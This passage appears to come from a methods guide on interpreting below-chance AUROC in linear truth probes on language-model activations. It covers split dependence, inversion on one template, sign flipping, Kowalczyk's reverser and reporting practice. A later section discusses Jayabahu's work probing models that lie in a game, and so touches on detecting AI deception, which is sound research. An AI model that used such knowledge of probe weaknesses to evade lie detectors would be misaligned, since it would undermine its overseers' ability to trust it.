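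The researcher next uses five folds of ten companies each, with every company in only one fold. The average AUROC within folds is 0.61, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.66 from resampling companies. On 300 newly written statements about 30 other companies, it is 0.59 (0.52 to 0.66). The inversion is gone, and the probe has a weak but real ability that the first split had hidden.

The AUROC on the original split stays between 0.29 and 0.36 when the penalty changes, so the penalty is not the cause. Using half as many companies leaves the score almost unchanged at 0.34, but using half as many statements per company lowers it to 0.25. Split dependence would produce this pattern because its effect depends on the size of the groups, not the number of groups.

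A text-only classifier has an AUROC of 0.30 on the original split and 0.51 when companies are kept together. Wording alone can therefore explain the inversion, but not the probe's AUROC of 0.61. Over many random splits, the probe's AUROC is 0.58 when only statements about the same company are compared, so the inversion comes from comparisons between companies.

A second problem is that the probe scores below chance on one of the four templates. With companies kept together, the AUROC is 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) on "has no offices in" and about 0.68 on the other three. The p-value for the below-chance result is about 0.01 after correcting for four templates. The probe is probably responding to familiar links between companies and places, which make statements true in the other templates but false in this one.

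To test this, the researcher trains two probes on 400 statements each. In the first probe's training set, a quarter of the statements use the fourth template, as in the full dataset, and the AUROC on that template is 0.39. In the second's, half do, and the AUROC rises to 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65), while the average on the other templates falls to 0.58. Both training sets are the same size, so size can't explain the change.

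The researcher can conclude that the 38% result came from splitting a balanced dataset by row. On unseen companies, the probe ranks true statements above false ones somewhat more often than not, using information beyond the wording. It reversed this ranking on one template. Changing the training mix removed the reversal, but 250 statements are too few to show that the new probe beats chance on that template. These results don't suggest that the model represents the opposite of the truth.

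### May the researcher flip the sign?

Reversing the original probe would have given an AUROC of 0.67 on the test set but only about 0.41 on the newly written statements. A researcher may flip a probe's sign only if the labels used to choose the sign are not also used to compute the final score.

Choosing the better sign on the test data means reporting max(a, 1 − a), where a is the original AUROC. If the probe is worthless and a has a standard deviation of σ, the reported value averages about

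0.5 + 0.8σ

The last column of the table assumes that the researcher also picks the best of 32 independent layers.

| Test examples (true + false) | Average of a | Average of max(a, 1 − a) | Average for the best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Flipping also doubles the false positives of a one-sided test from 5% to 10%, unless the researcher applies the same rule to every shuffle.

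Software can flip the sign without the researcher noticing. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the R package pROC chooses the direction from the class medians by default. Randomized data therefore give an AUROC above 0.5 on average, and the page tells users to set the direction themselves when resampling. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) reports that a published comparison of methods for analyzing gene activity apparently left this setting on its default, so some scores may have been 1 minus the correct value.

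*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) describes it as typical in medical statistics to choose the direction that gives an AUROC of at least 0.5. That makes sense for a new blood marker if nobody knows whether illness raises or lowers it. A probe trained on labels already has a direction, so an AUROC below 0.5 is part of the result.

Someone has to choose the sign of a CCS probe, which is why *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) calls the method semi-supervised. This choice can inflate results even when the sample is large. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Roger that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC with no fitting beyond the choice of sign, so they compared their probes with 10 million random ones whose signs they had set in the same way.

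### Kowalczyk's reverser

Kowalczyk proposed a way to choose the sign for data that may show anti-learning. The "reverser" uses only the training set:

1. Hold out each training example in turn, fit a probe on the rest and score the held-out example.
2. Compute the AUROC of these scores.
3. Fit the final probe on the whole training set, and multiply its scores by −1 if that AUROC was below 0.5.

A second version fits a line to the cross-validated scores, so it can correct the cut-off as well as the sign.

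In the win-loss game with 200 equally likely deciding players, Kowalczyk's theorem guarantees that a reversed probe trained on ten rounds has at least an 80% chance of an AUROC of 0.90 or higher. The guarantee requires every training round to have a different deciding player. With 20 rounds, it weakens to at least a 37% chance of an AUROC of 0.80 or higher. If the same player decides two training rounds, each round helps the probe classify the other correctly, so the cross-validated AUROC may rise above 0.5, in which case the reverser doesn't flip the probe's sign. A few such cases made the results vary widely in Kowalczyk's simulation.

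The method can also fail because its inner probes train on fewer examples than the final one, so they may still invert at a sample size where the final probe no longer does. Nor does it distinguish anti-learning from split dependence. In the company dataset, holding out training statements one at a time would give a low AUROC, and the reverser would flip a probe that works on new companies. Keeping each company's statements in the same inner fold would prevent this. If a cue reverses only in the test data, the inner cross-validation can't detect the reversal, and the reverser does nothing.

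Even a correctly chosen flip may not work on another dataset. In the earlier example, where truth has strength 1 and a second cue has strength 2, flipping the probe raises its AUROC from 0.03 to 0.97 on the dataset where the second cue reverses, but lowers it to 0.001 on familiar statements and to 0.26 where that cue is absent. A reversed probe therefore needs testing on new data, like any other probe.

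### What to report

A reader can judge a below-chance result only if the report includes:

- the AUROC with its original sign, together with accuracy and the majority-class rate
- a 95% interval, what the researcher resampled to get it, and whether that included refitting the probe
- the number of examples in each class, for the training set, the test set and each subgroup
- the unit of the split, such as statement, pair or company, and any preprocessing done before it
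- the penalty, how the researcher chose it and whether it applies to the intercept
- the results for every layer and seed, and the reason for highlighting any one of them
- the scores of frozen probes beside those of refitted ones
- the exact training prompts
- the checks that the researcher ran and the explanations that remain open

Several of these items match Jayabahu's recommendations to train truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, report frozen and refitted scores together, and give the uncertainty of every score. Jayabahu's main comparison lacks uncertainties because the records no longer contained the number of test examples in each class.

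Jayabahu also recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer and reporting the model's lies separately for each correct answer, which exposes a model that always gives the same reply. Token positions also need care because chat formats put different numbers of tokens before a reply, so "third from the end" can refer to different tokens in two models.

These recommendations come from one game with single-token answers, and nobody has tested them on longer deceptive replies. Training on deceptive contexts also requires labeled examples of deception.

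The wording of the result should match the evidence. "The probe ranked the statements in the wrong order" describes a measurement, while "the model represents the opposite of the truth" is a much stronger claim. These invented examples stay close to the measurements:

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| One low score on a small test set | "The AUROC was 0.41 on 100 statements (95% interval 0.30 to 0.52), which is compatible with chance." |
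| The inversion disappears with a grouped split | "The AUROC was 0.33 when we split by statement and 0.61 when we kept companies together. We attribute the low score to the split." |
| A frozen probe inverts and a refitted one works | "The frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.05 on negated statements and a refitted probe had one of 0.97. Information that separates true from false statements was still linearly readable." |
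| A frozen probe inverts and nobody has refitted it | "The probe inverted on the new prompts. We did not test whether a refitted probe would recover the label." |
| Refitted probes are at chance | "Linear probes trained on 400 examples did not detect the label at any of the 32 layers." |
| The inversion persists and no check explains it | "The AUROC stayed below 0.3 on newly written statements and with all five seeds. We have not identified the cause." |
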